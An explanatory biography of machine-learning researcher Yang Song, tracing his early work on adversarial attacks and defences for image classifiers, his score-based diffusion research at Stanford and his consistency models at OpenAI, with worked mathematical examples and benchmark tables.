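# Yang Song: a professional biography, from Tsinghua and Stanford to OpenAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs

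## Tsinghua, the move to Stanford, and early work on fooling image classifiers (2012–2018)

Yang Song (宋飏) is a machine-learning researcher whose doctoral work supplied much of the mathematics behind diffusion models, which generate images, video and audio by removing noise step by step. His career began with a safety problem, how easily an attacker can make an image classifier fail. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Stanford, worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, and then became Research Principal at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division. According to his homepage, he co-leads research there with the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Many researchers share his name, and the computer-science bibliography dblp lists him as "Yang Song 0011".

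### Tsinghua and the papers of 2016

Song studied mathematics and physics at Tsinghua from 2012 to 2016 and graduated magna cum laude. His 2022 curriculum vitae also lists the university's Academic Talent Program and a Microsoft-IEEE scholarship, which went to 36 undergraduates in China in 2015, three of them at Tsinghua. In 2016 he had four papers at major machine-learning conferences.

He wrote three of these papers with Jun Zhu, a machine-learning professor at Tsinghua. All three concern Bayesian inference, which represents uncertainty as a probability distribution and updates it as data come in. One presents a method for filling the gaps in a large, mostly empty table, such as a table of customers' ratings, without manual tuning. Another, led by Chang Liu, gives two methods for drawing random samples from distributions on curved surfaces such as spheres. The third, the most theoretical,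 recasts a version of Bayes' rule as a regression problem and settles an open question about whether an existing estimator converges to the right answer.

Song wrote the fourth paper with Alexander Schwing, Richard Zemel and Raquel Urtasun, and it came out of a stay in Toronto funded by Tsinghua's physics department. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. The usual loss is smooth and easy to reduce, but it is often not the measure that the user cares about. In a ranking task, that measure may be average precision, which is calculated by finding, at each relevant item in the ranked list, the share of items so far that are relevant, and then averaging those shares. Average precision changes only in jumps, when two items swap places, so it has no useful gradient. *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (Song,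 Schwing and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem by extending to deep networks a theorem that earlier researchers had proved for linear models. The network makes its normal prediction, then a second one after adjusting its scores by a small multiple of the true loss, and the difference between the two shows which way to move the weights.

The method helped mainly when some of the labels were wrong. With correct labels, it scored a mean average precision of 69.5 at recognising ten human actions in photographs, slightly below the best alternative at 69.9. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, it scored 57.8, while the two alternatives fell to 47.3 and 45.7.

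### Stanford and the problem of the normalizing constant

In 2016 Song turned down a fellowship from Columbia and began a PhD in computer science at Stanford under Stefano Ermon. He spent two summers early in the doctorate working in industry. His current *cv* lists his hosts as Nate Kushman at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, in 2017, and Urtasun, by then chief scientist of Uber's self-driving unit (Uber ATG), in Toronto in 2018. At Uber he wrote an imitation-learning algorithm, which learns by copying examples of behaviour, to build a traffic simulator for autonomous cars. At Microsoft he used generative models to defend image classifiers, and this project set the direction of his doctorate.

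A generative model learns the pattern of a dataset well enough to produce new examples like it. Many such models do this by learning a probability distribution, which assigns high values to images resembling the dataset and very low values to images such as television static. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as height, the chance of any exact value is zero, so statisticians use a probability density, which gives probability per unit, such as per centimetre. The area under the density curve between two heights is the chance of falling between them, and the total area must equal one. Researchers also speak of densities for digital images, although pixels take whole-number values and the total is strictly a sum.

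That total causes the trouble. Take an image of two pixels, each either black or white. Only four images exist. Suppose a neural network gives them the following scores: 6 for black-black, 1 for black-white, 1 for white-black and 2 for white-white. These are not yet probabilities, because they add up to 10. Dividing each by 10 gives 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which do add up to one. The 10 is the normalizing constant, usually written Z:

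p(x) = f(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of f over every possible image.

Z is easy to compute when there are only four possible images. But a colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 colour values, each from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images is 256 to the power 3,072, which has 7,399 digits. Computing Z exactly would mean scoring all of them. Song came to regard this as a major obstacle, and the abstract of his doctoral thesis, on his *publications* page, begins with this problem.

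One solution is to build the distribution from small pieces. PixelCNN, a generative model that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2016, predicts the probability of each value in an image from the values before it, row by row, and multiplies these probabilities. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel is black with probability 0.7, and if it is black, the second is black with probability 6/7, so both are black with probability 0.6, as before. Each prediction needs normalizing over only 256 options, so the whole photograph requires 3,072 × 256 numbers, under 800,000. Generating an image is slow because the model produces one value at a time. But it can compute the exact probability it assigns to a given image, which Song's first Stanford project on classifiers required.

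### PixelDefend

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that a classifier gets it wrong although a person would not. In the standard version, the attacker changes each colour value in a real photograph very slightly. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested such attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard classifier labelled 92% of the unaltered test images correctly, but it got none right under the strongest attack they tried, which changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

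They hypothesized that such images, however normal they look, are improbable under the distribution that produced the training data. A classifier is trained on almost no images like these and so performs badly on them, much as one trained on handwritten digits would perform badly on photographs of house numbers. To test this, they trained a PixelCNN on clean images only, with no information about the attacks or the classifier. It assigned systematically lower probabilities to attacked images.

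The defence then works in three steps.

1. *Detection.* The PixelCNN computes the probability of an incoming image and ranks it among the training images. The rank yields a p-value, a measure of how unusual the image would be if it came from the same source as the training data. If 499 of 50,000 training images were at least as improbable as the new one, the p-value would be 500/50,001, or about 0.01.
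2. *Purification.* The algorithm searches near the image for a more probable one. An exact search is out of reach, so it goes through the image value by value and picks whatever the PixelCNN finds most probable within a fixed distance of the original. With a limit of 16, a colour value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136.
3. *Classification.* The cleaned image goes to the ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

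The detection results only partly support the hypothesis. Random noise of the same size also made images improbable, yet the classifier still labelled 87% of those correctly. Low probability therefore cannot fully explain why adversarial images work. Song and his co-authors attributed the difference to a bias that many neural networks share.

If the limit on purification is too small, the attack still works, and if it is too large, every image drifts towards the same most probable picture. An "adaptive" version leaves an image alone when its probability is already high, but the researchers chose the cut-off knowing the possible attacks, which weakens the claim that the defence works without such knowledge. The table gives the accuracy Song and colleagues reported, in per cent. "Attacked" means accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, with changes of up to 8 per colour value on CIFAR-10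 and up to 25 on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Adversarial training, the main rival, trains the classifier on attacked images. The iterative kind uses stronger attacks than the one-step kind.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Fashion MNIST, clean | Fashion MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Iterative adversarial training | 87 | 32 | 91 | 63 |
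| PixelDefend alone | 85 | 46 | 88 | 74 |
| PixelDefend with one-step adversarial training | 88 | 69 | 89 | 76 |
| Adaptive PixelDefend with one-step adversarial training | 90 | 70 | 91 | 84 |

The paper's headline gains, from 32% to 70% and from 63% to 84%, are the differences between the second row and the last. PixelDefend alone accounts for less than half of the improvement on CIFAR-10.

Song and his co-authors had tried to fool the purifier and the classifier together, failed, and invited others to try. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that the defence was much weaker than reported. PixelDefend alone kept 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, rather than 46%.

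The idea of purification outlasted PixelDefend's original result, and later researchers replaced PixelCNN with diffusion models. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) places PixelDefend among the early methods in the line of work it continues. In its tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure, a well-known diffusion-based purifier, was 42% accurate under attack, and the paper's own best method was 62% accurate. These figures depend heavily on the attack used. The paper's best method scored 76% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that tends to overstate the robustness of this type of defence.

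Other researchers have used generative models mainly to produce training data for classifiers, rather than to filter their inputs. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) object that purification is slow, because the generative model has to run on every incoming image, and that attackers who adapt to its randomness have beaten it. They favor adversarial training on very large numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model as the stronger approach. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier, which trained on 50 million such images and also learned from the diffusion model's internal features, was 72% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 55% for a different network with plain adversarial training.

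Even at 72%, an attacker can defeat the classifier on more than a quarter of these very small pictures. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. In 2021 Song co-wrote a study that used score-based models, which he had helped to create, directly as classifiers. They classified unaltered images well by the standards of generative models but remained vulnerable to adversarial changes. According to the abstract on Song's *publications* page, they "do not yet deliver on the promise" of robustness.

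### Images made from scratch

PixelDefend, like nearly every defence of its time, assumed that the attacker starts from a real image and changes it a little. Song's next paper on the subject, *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), written with Rui Shu, Kushman and Ermon, dropped that assumption. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people label one way and the classifier another, which includes slightly changed real images as a special case. For example, someone who wants to deceive a self-driving car could manufacture a new stop sign, with a different font or size, that every driver would recognise and the car's classifier would not, instead of putting stickers on an existing sign.

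If a picture of a cat changes by only a few shades, researchers can safely assume that it still shows a cat, but not if they drop the limit on the size of the change and use a wholly new picture. The team therefore had a generative model produce images of a chosen class and asked five people to check each one. The majority decided what the image showed.

The main finding was that defences built against small changes do not protect against images made from scratch. This held even for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can alter the classifier's answer. The proofs remain correct, and Song and colleagues say they did not break these defences, because they considered a different threat model, meaning different assumptions about what the attacker can do. But the result does undermine the habit of treating a certificate against small changes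 as evidence of general safety, because a real attacker has no reason to keep changes small.

Song returned to defending classifiers in a 2019 technical report with Ermon and Shengjia Zhao, now chief scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs. They proposed adding noise to a classifier's outputs so that an attacker learns little from each query, and proved a minimum number of queries that any attacker would need. The guarantee holds only if the attacker does not know the classifier's internal parameters, whereas PixelDefend was meant to stop a stronger attacker.

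Song presented this work partly as safety research. The PixelDefend paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, and acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute. His 2022 CV also lists AI safety among his research topics. J.P. Morgan's profile of Song, published when the bank gave him a fellowship in 2020, has the clearest account of how the two halves of his early research fitted together. According to the profile, he was mainly interested in the intersection of robust machine learning and generative modeling. He wanted to use generative models to understand the distribution of anomalous inputs, and then detect or defend against them. This required models that captured distributions more accurately, so he was also working on new architectures and training methods.

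## Score-based models, the doctorate and its awards (2019–2022)

By 2019 Song was working mainly on generative models themselves, and the normalizing constant Z was still an obstacle. PixelCNN, the model behind PixelDefend, avoids the problem only by restricting the network's design. Song's doctoral work instead replaced the probability density with the slope of its logarithm, which does not involve Z.

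### The score function

The score function, written ∇ log p(x), is the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density p(x). For a single quantity such as height, the gradient is a slope. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, it is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value, that together give the direction in which changing the image raises the log density fastest.

Z disappears because of how logarithms treat division. If p(x) = f(x) / Z, then

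log p(x) = log f(x) − log Z.

Z is the same number whichever image x happens to be. A constant has a slope of zero, which leaves

∇ log p(x) = ∇ log f(x).

A neural network can therefore learn a score function without having to ensure that the probabilities add up to one. Song pointed out in *Diffusion and Score-Based Generative Models* (2022), a tutorial at MIT, that replacing the density with the score loses no information, because integrating the score recovers the density. But slopes exist only for quantities that vary continuously, so the method is awkward for discrete data such as text.

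Suppose that heights follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with a mean μ of 170 cm and a standard deviation σ of 10 cm. The density is

p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / Z, where Z = σ√(2π), or about 25.1.

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

score = −(x − μ) / σ².

At 190 cm the score is −20/100 = −0.2, at 165 cm it is +0.05, and at the mean it is zero. The score points towards the mean and grows in size with distance from it.

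Langevin dynamics, a procedure from physics, uses the score to draw random samples. It starts anywhere and repeats one rule:

new x = x + ε × score + √(2ε) × z,

where ε is a small step size and z is a fresh random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Take ε = 8, so that √(2ε) = 4, and start at 200 cm, where the score is −0.3. If the first random number is 0.5, the new height is 200 − 2.4 + 2 = 199.6 cm. There the score is −0.296, and if the next random number is −1, the height becomes 199.6 − 2.4 − 4 = 193.2 cm.

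The random term keeps the runs from all ending at 170 cm, so the heights from many long runs spread out almost exactly as the population does. At this step size, their standard deviation settles at 10.2 cm instead of the population's 10 cm, and the error shrinks as ε gets smaller.

### Learning a score from data

For heights the formula is known, but nobody has a formula for the density of photographs. Aapo Hyvärinen solved this problem in 2005 with a method called score matching. The obvious way to train a model s(x) is to minimize its average squared distance from the true score, which is unknown. Hyvärinen proved that, up to a constant, this is the same as minimizing a quantity that requires only the data. In one dimension that quantity is half the average squared distance in disguise:

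the average over the data of s′(x) + ½ s(x)²,

where s′ is the slope of s. The height example shows that it works. Try models of the form s(x) = −a(x − 170), with a unknown. The slope is −a, and the average of (x − 170)² is the variance, 100, so the quantity equals −a + 50a². It is smallest at a = 0.01, which is 1/σ², the correct answer.

In many dimensions, s′ becomes a sum of slopes, one for each colour value, and each slope needs a separate pass through the network. *Sliced Score Matching* (Song, Garg and colleagues, 2019) reduces this computation by comparing the two scores only along a random direction, chosen separately for each data point, and averaging the results. With one direction per data point, a small colour photograph requires two gradient operations instead of 3,073. In the paper's tests, the exact method ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics processor above 400 dimensions,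 while the sliced version kept running.

They also proved that the sliced method finds the right parameters given enough data, provided the model can represent the true distribution, which real models often cannot. On handwritten digits, the best sliced version matched scores far better than its rivals, but the same network assigned the test digits much higher probabilities when trained directly to maximize probability.

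Song's image generators mostly used denoising score matching, another way to reduce the computation, which Pascal Vincent had found in 2011. It adds Gaussian noise to a training image and trains the network to point back towards the original. If a colour value is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns it into 0.62, the Gaussian formula gives a target of −0.12/0.01 = −12. The network receives only the noisy image, which many originals could have produced, so its best answer is the average of their targets. Vincent proved that this average is the score of the noisy data. The drawback is that the network learns the score of noisy images rather than clean ones.

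### Noise at many levels

Song had first trained models with sliced score matching and used their scores in Langevin dynamics. In his blog post *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, he recalls his surprise that this failed to produce reasonable images even of handwritten digits. His next paper, which has the same title (Song and Ermon, 2019), explains why the method failed and how to fix it.

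One difficulty is that real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the score is undefined outside it. When Song and Ermon trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, its error fell and then fluctuated erratically. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, almost invisible to the eye, was enough to stabilize the training.

But so little noise leaves most of the space empty. The network has no training examples there, so its scores are poor, yet Langevin dynamics has to start there, from an image of random static. The sampler can fail even with perfect scores. Song and Ermon tested it with exact scores on a distribution with a fifth of its data in one cluster and four-fifths in another, far away, and it still got the proportions wrong. Inside the smaller cluster, the log density is log(1/5) plus a term for the cluster's shape. Differentiation removes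 log(1/5), just as it removes log Z. The score therefore contains almost no information about how large each cluster is, except in the nearly empty region between them.

Heavy noise fills the gaps between clusters but ruins the pictures, so Song and Ermon used both heavy and light noise. They trained a single network at ten noise levels, with standard deviations falling from 1 to 0.01, each about 60% of the one before. The network receives the noise level along with the image. To generate a picture, the sampler starts with static and takes 100 Langevin steps using the scores for the heaviest noise. It then repeats the process at each lower level, starting from the previous result. At the last level the noise is imperceptible. In the two-cluster test, this procedure recovered the right proportions. A version with only the lightest noise level failed to produce reasonable photographs.

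The main rivals were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. GANs made sharp pictures, but this adversarial training was often unstable, and Song and Ermon's method does not need it. On CIFAR-10 the method achieved an Inception score of 8.87, a record for models that do not use class labels, though its lead over the previous best of 8.80 was smaller than the measurement's uncertainty of 0.12. The Inception score is higher when a standard classifier recognises the generated images confidently and they cover many classes. On FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, the model scored 25.3, behind two rivals in the paper's comparison that scored 21.7 and 18.9. The result mattered mostly because an unfamiliar method had caught up with years of work on GANs.

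### Diffusion models and the Google Brain internship

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the first diffusion models in 2015, using a chain of small steps to turn data into noise and a network that learns to reverse each step. Song says in his blog post that he arrived at score-based models without knowing of this work, and that the use of many noise levels is "by no means unique" to score-based models. He had learned of the 2015 method by the time he and Ermon finished their 2019 paper, because they discuss it under related work. They objected that it needed thousands of tiny steps during training.

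Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel largely removed that objection in 2020. Their denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) generated images as good as those of GANs, with an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10. They showed that its training objective is essentially a weighted sum of denoising score matching objectives, the kind Song and Ermon had used. Song credits them with first revealing the deeper connection between the two methods. He and Ermon had meanwhile extended their own approach from images of about 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256, but its FID on CIFAR-10 was still 10.87. *Video Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, credits Hyvärinen with the score function, Vincent with the denoising objective, and Song and his co-authors with the score-based generators built on them.

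In the summer of 2020 Song was an intern at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. His hosts were Ben Poole, Diederik Kingma, Abhishek Kumar and Sohl-Dickstein himself. All four became co-authors, with Ermon, of the paper that joined the two lines of research. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, replaced the ten noise levels, or the thousand steps of DDPM, with noise that grows continuously. A stochastic differential equation describes how a quantity changes over a tiny interval of time when part of the change is random. The forward equation, which turns an image into noise, is

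dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw.

Here f is a steady drift, dw is a tiny random disturbance and g sets its strength. The researchers choose f and g by hand, so this half requires no learning. The reverse equation, which Brian Anderson had published in 1982, turns noise back into an image:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄,

where time runs backwards and dw̄ is the random disturbance in that direction. The only unknown is ∇ log pₜ(x), the score of the data after noise has been accumulating for a time t, and a network can learn it by denoising.

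In the height example, suppose that noise has widened the standard deviation from 10 to 20 cm, with f = 0 and g = 1. At 210 cm the score is −40/400 = −0.1. For a reverse step of 16 time units, dt is −16, and the first term equals (0 + 0.1) × (−16) = −1.6. The step therefore moves the height 1.6 cm towards the mean and adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 cm.

In this framework, the two older methods correspond to different choices of f and g. Song and Ermon's 2019 model keeps adding noise to the image, so the variance grows. DDPM shrinks the image slightly as it adds noise, which keeps the variance steady. Because both methods fit the same framework, parts of one could be used in the other. One new sampler alternates a step of the reverse equation with a Langevin step that corrects its errors. For a model of the 2019 type, this improved FID from 4.98 to 3.62, while doubling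 the number of ordinary steps improved it only to 4.88. The correction made almost no difference for DDPM.

Song and his co-authors also derived a version without randomness, the probability flow equation, which halves the score term and drops the noise. In the example above, it would move the height by 0.8 cm every time. Individual paths differ from those of the random version, but the overall distribution at each moment is the same. Each image now corresponds to exactly one pattern of noise, so the model can compute the probability of a given image, for which PixelDefend had relied on PixelCNN. The best model for this purpose reached 2.99 bits per colour value, a record for its type of test. An ideal compression program based on the model would need roughly that much space per value, compared with 8 bits for the raw value.

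The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for models that do not use class labels. StyleGAN2-ADA was the strongest GAN in the comparison.

| Model | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN | 4.60 | 65.9 |
| Song and Ermon, 2019 | 8.87 | 25.3 |
| Song and Ermon, 2020 | 8.40 | 10.9 |
| DDPM, 2020 | 9.46 | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, 2020 | 9.83 | 2.92 |
| Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020 | 9.89 | 2.20 |

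The new mathematics accounts for only part of the last row. A redesigned network with the old, stepwise training objective already reached an FID of 2.45. Training on continuous noise brought it to 2.38, and doubling the network's depth to 2.20. The equations contributed more to what researchers could do with a trained model. By Bayes' rule, the score of an image given some evidence y is the sum of two terms:

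∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x).

The first term comes from the trained model, and the second describes how the image produces the evidence. A single model can therefore colour a black-and-white photograph or fill in a missing patch without retraining. Song, Liyue Shen and colleagues later used the same idea to reconstruct medical scans from partial measurements. According to the abstract on Song's *publications* page, their method matched or beat supervised learning on several tasks and worked much better with measurement processes not seen in training.

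Score-based models still generated samples more slowly than GANs, a problem Song took up again at OpenAI with consistency models. By his MIT tutorial in December 2022, he was using "score-based generative model" and "diffusion model" interchangeably. He opened the tutorial with images from recent text-to-image systems, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, to show what generative models could do.

### Awards, teaching and thesis

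The paper on stochastic differential equations won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Stanford AI Lab and the conference's announcement, as reposted by the research company VinAI, both list it among the winners. ICLR accepted 860 of 2,997 submissions, according to the Quebec AI institute Mila (2021), and Song's 2022 CV says eight papers, or 0.27% of submissions, won the award. The organisers drew up a shortlist from the reviews and sent it to a separate committee of experts. The 2019 paper had won no prize, but the NeurIPS conference selected it for a talk, which Song's CV lists as a top 0.5% honour.

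Apple and J.P. Morgan also supported Song's doctorate. Apple lists him among the 12 recipients of its 2020 PhD fellowship in AI and machine learning, which came with two years of research funding and a mentor at the company. MIT Media Lab's *Ishwarya Ananthabhotla and Jaya Narain among 2020 Apple Scholars in AI/ML* (2020) confirms the year and the number. J.P. Morgan (2020) lists him as one of its 13 fellows that year.

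Song was a finalist for a 2020 fellowship from Facebook (now Meta, his current employer) but did not win one. Meta Research's *Announcing the recipients of the 2020 Facebook Fellowship awards* (2020) lists two fellows and eight finalists in machine learning, including Song as a finalist. Across all subjects, 36 fellows and 54 finalists were chosen from 1,876 applications, so about 4.8% of applicants became finalists or fellows. His CV gives a rounded, more favourable figure, the top 4% of 1,800.

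Song himself is the source for several other honours. His 2022 CV lists a Stanford School of Engineering fellowship from 2016 and a Rising Star Award from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, which went to 17 Chinese researchers and entrepreneurs in 2021. His current CV adds that he was a "Meritorious Winner" of the same conference's Yunfan Award in 2023. The 2022 CV also lists a 2020 grant from Google of 18 months' computing time on 20 machines with its specialised AI chips, which Song valued at about $2.3 million.

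Song helped build Stanford's course CS236 (Deep Generative Models). He led the teaching assistants when it was first offered in 2018, assisted again in 2019, and co-taught it with Ermon to 174 students in autumn 2021. He also mentored younger researchers, including Sahaj Garg, joint first author of the sliced score matching paper, and Chenlin Meng, who worked with him on several later papers about score-based models.

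His thesis, *Learning to Generate Data by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2022), presents this research in three parts: learning a score function from a limited set of examples, generating new data with it, and recovering accurate probabilities.

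## OpenAI, the strategic explorations team and the postponed Caltech post (2022–2025)

Song spent much of his last half-year at Stanford giving talks. His 2022 CV lists 22 between January and May of that year, 20 of them at 17 universities and the other two at DeepMind and NVIDIA. Two notices from that February, University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Yang Song presentation* (2022) and Penn Engineering's *CIS Seminar* (2022), advertise a talk with the same title as his thesis. He had given it on 10 January at Caltech, whose announcement of the event, *Frontiers in Computing + Mathematical Sciences Symposium* (2022), describes the speakers as "talented faculty candidates". Many of the other talks were probably job interviews too.

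Song initially went to OpenAI instead. His current CV lists him as a Member of Technical Staff there from 2022 to 2025 but doesn't give a starting month. MIT's page for his tutorial on 12 December 2022 still lists his affiliation as Stanford.

### Why one big step fails

*Consistency Models* (2023), which Song wrote with Prafulla Dhariwal, Mark Chen and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, addressed the main weakness of diffusion models, their slow sampling. A diffusion model runs its network at every step, so it typically needs 10 to 2,000 times as much computing to produce an image as a GAN, which runs its network once. Song's best model of 2020 needed 2,000 runs per image. Better numerical methods had since cut the number to about ten, with some loss of quality.

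The earlier example of heights, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, shows why a diffusion model cannot simply take one large step. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation t widens the spread to √(100 + t²), which is 26 cm when t = 24. The 2023 paper writes the probability flow equation, the version of the diffusion process without randomness, as

dx/dt = −t ∇ log pₜ(x).

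For heights, the right-hand side equals t(x − 170)/(100 + t²). At x = 196 cm and t = 24, this slope is 24 × 26/676, or about 0.923. A single step from there to t = 0 gives 196 − 24 × 0.923, or about 173.8 cm. Four equal steps give 177.9 cm and eight give 178.9 cm, while the exact answer is 180 cm. The single step gives the average of all the true heights that noise could have turned into 196 cm, and with photographs, averaging the many possible originals in this way produces a blurry image.

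### The same-endpoint rule

The exact path has a simple form in this example: a height that is one standard deviation above the mean stays one standard deviation above it as the noise shrinks. The path that ends at 180 cm therefore passes through 196 cm at t = 24 and 182.5 cm at t = 7.5. A function that jumps straight to the end is

f(x, t) = 170 + (x − 170) × 10/√(100 + t²),

and it returns 180 for both points. Song and his co-authors call such a function a consistency function, because its output is the same everywhere on a path:

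f(xₜ, t) = f(xₛ, s) for any two noise levels t and s on one path.

Nobody can write this function down for images. A consistency model is a neural network that learns to approximate it and, once trained, can turn static into a picture in one run.

The rule alone is not enough, because a network that returned the same grey square for every input would obey it perfectly. The model must also leave an image unchanged at the lowest noise level, ε. The researchers built this condition into the design:

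f(x, t) = c_skip(t) x + c_out(t) F(x, t),

where F is an ordinary network and the two multipliers equal 1 and 0 at t = ε. With colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, ε was 0.002 and the highest noise level was 80.

Training requires pairs of neighbouring points on the same path. One method, consistency distillation, takes them from a finished diffusion model. It adds noise of level tₙ₊₁ to a training image and uses the diffusion model's score to take one small step down the path, to level tₙ. The loss is the average of

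λ(tₙ) × d( f_θ(xₙ₊₁, tₙ₊₁), f_θ⁻(x̂ₙ, tₙ) ).

xₙ₊₁ is the noisier image and x̂ₙ the slightly cleaner one, d measures how much two images differ, and λ is the weight given to each noise level (it was 1 throughout). The network's current weights are θ, and θ⁻ is a running average of its past weights. Each update changes only θ, so the output for the cleaner image serves as a target for the noisier image's output. At the lowest noise level, the built-in condition fixes the right answer. The network learns to match that answer at the next level, and correct answers spread upwards from there to pure static.

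Consistency training, the other method, needs no diffusion model. It adds the same random pattern z to the same image x at two strengths, giving x + tₙ₊₁z and x + tₙz. These two points rarely lie on the same path, but the direction between them is right on average, for the same reason that denoising recovers the score. Song and colleagues argued that the two methods' losses agree as the gaps between noise levels shrink.

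### What one step achieved

Distillation gave a one-step FID of 3.55 on CIFAR-10 and 6.20 on ImageNet 64×64, a large collection of labelled photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Both were records for turning a diffusion model into a one-step generator. Progressive distillation, the leading rival method, had scored 8.34 and 15.39. Some of that lead came from using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that relies on another neural network, as the distance measure d. When Song and his co-authors used LPIPS with progressive distillation too, its ImageNet score improved to 7.88.

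A user can use more computation to get a better picture, by adding some noise back to the result and jumping again. A second jump improved the scores to 2.93 and 4.70. Like diffusion models, consistency models can colour a black-and-white photograph or sharpen a low-resolution one without being trained for either task.

One-step quality was still worse than that of the best alternatives. The diffusion model EDM reached 2.04 on CIFAR-10 with 35 network runs, and the GAN StyleGAN2-ADA reached 2.92 with one run. Consistency training without a diffusion model did much worse, at 8.70 and 13.0, which weakened the case for consistency models as an independent family.

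### Two rounds of repairs

In *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, Song and Dhariwal (2023) tried to close that gap. A distilled model can rarely outperform the diffusion model it learns from. They also distrusted LPIPS, because its network and the one used to compute FID are both trained on ImageNet, so using LPIPS in training can make the FID score misleadingly good.

They found a mistake in the theory of the earlier paper. Suppose that everyone in a dataset is exactly 170 cm tall, and that a model has a single adjustable number θ, its guess at that height. If the target comes from an older guess θ⁻, then as the noise levels multiply, the loss approaches the average of

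(1 − σ_min/σ)² (θ − θ⁻)²,

where σ is the noise level and σ_min the lowest one. The true height, 170, appears nowhere in it. The model learns to agree with its own past and gets no information from the data. The remedy was to stop averaging past weights and use an exact copy of the current network as the target, fixed for the duration of each update. With that change the gradient, suitably rescaled, does pull θ towards 170.

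They replaced LPIPS with a formula from robust statistics, √(‖x − y‖² + c²) − c, with c about 0.03 for CIFAR-10. Doubling a large error from 1 to 2 roughly doubles this penalty, from 0.97 to 1.97, whereas a squared-error penalty would quadruple, so a few bad pairs disturb training less. The number of noise levels now started at about 10 and doubled at intervals until it reached about 1,280.

The one-step scores fell to 2.51 and 3.25, better than distillation's two-step scores. The paper describes these as improvements of 3.5 and 4 times over earlier consistency training, but the networks were also twice as deep. At the original depth the scores were 2.83 and 4.02, a little over three times better. With two steps, the deeper CIFAR-10 model reached 2.24, close to the 2.20 of Song's 2020 diffusion model, which has the same architecture and needs 2,000 steps. ICLR selected the paper for a talk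 in 2024.

Any fixed set of noise levels introduces error, because each step only approximates the path. In *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models* (2024), Lu and Song removed the gaps between noise levels. A consistency function does not change along a path, so its rate of change there is zero, and the network can learn from that directly. Song had proposed this in 2023, but the training was unstable.

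Cheng Lu and Song traced the trouble to the way the network receives the noise level. They rewrote the noising process as

xₜ = cos(t) x₀ + sin(t) z,

where x₀ is the image, z is noise with the same standard deviation as the data, and t runs from 0 (a clean image) to π/2 (pure noise). Translated into these terms, earlier models received the logarithm of tan(t), which changes without limit as t approaches π/2. The new model receives t itself. Lu and Song also divided the rate of change by its own size plus 0.1, so that no single example could produce a huge update.

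These changes let them train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 512×512 images. With two steps, it had an FID of 1.88, against 1.73 for the diffusion model it learned from, which runs its network 126 times per image. They describe the remaining gap to diffusion models as "within 10%". That is true for the 512×512 images (9%) and CIFAR-10 (2.06 against 2.01), but the gap is 11% on ImageNet 64×64 (1.48 against 1.33).

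The table compares the FID scores. The networks differ, so part of the improvement on ImageNet comes from newer architectures.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, two steps | ImageNet 64×64, one step | ImageNet 64×64, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, 2023 | 3.55 | 2.93 | 6.20 | 4.70 |
| Training from scratch, 2023 | 8.70 | 5.83 | 13.0 | 11.1 |
| Improved training from scratch, deeper network | 2.51 | 2.24 | 3.25 | 2.77 |
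| Continuous-time distillation | 3.66 | 2.52 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
| Continuous-time training from scratch | 2.85 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 1.48 |

Training from scratch works better than distillation on small images but not on large ones. At 512×512 pixels, the largest model trained from scratch scored 3.76 with two steps, twice the distilled model's figure (lower is better). Methods that train a second network alongside the generator also remained competitive. One of them, DMD2, had already scored 1.28 on ImageNet 64×64 in a single step. Song wrote on X that the work was "one step closer to real-time multimodal generation".

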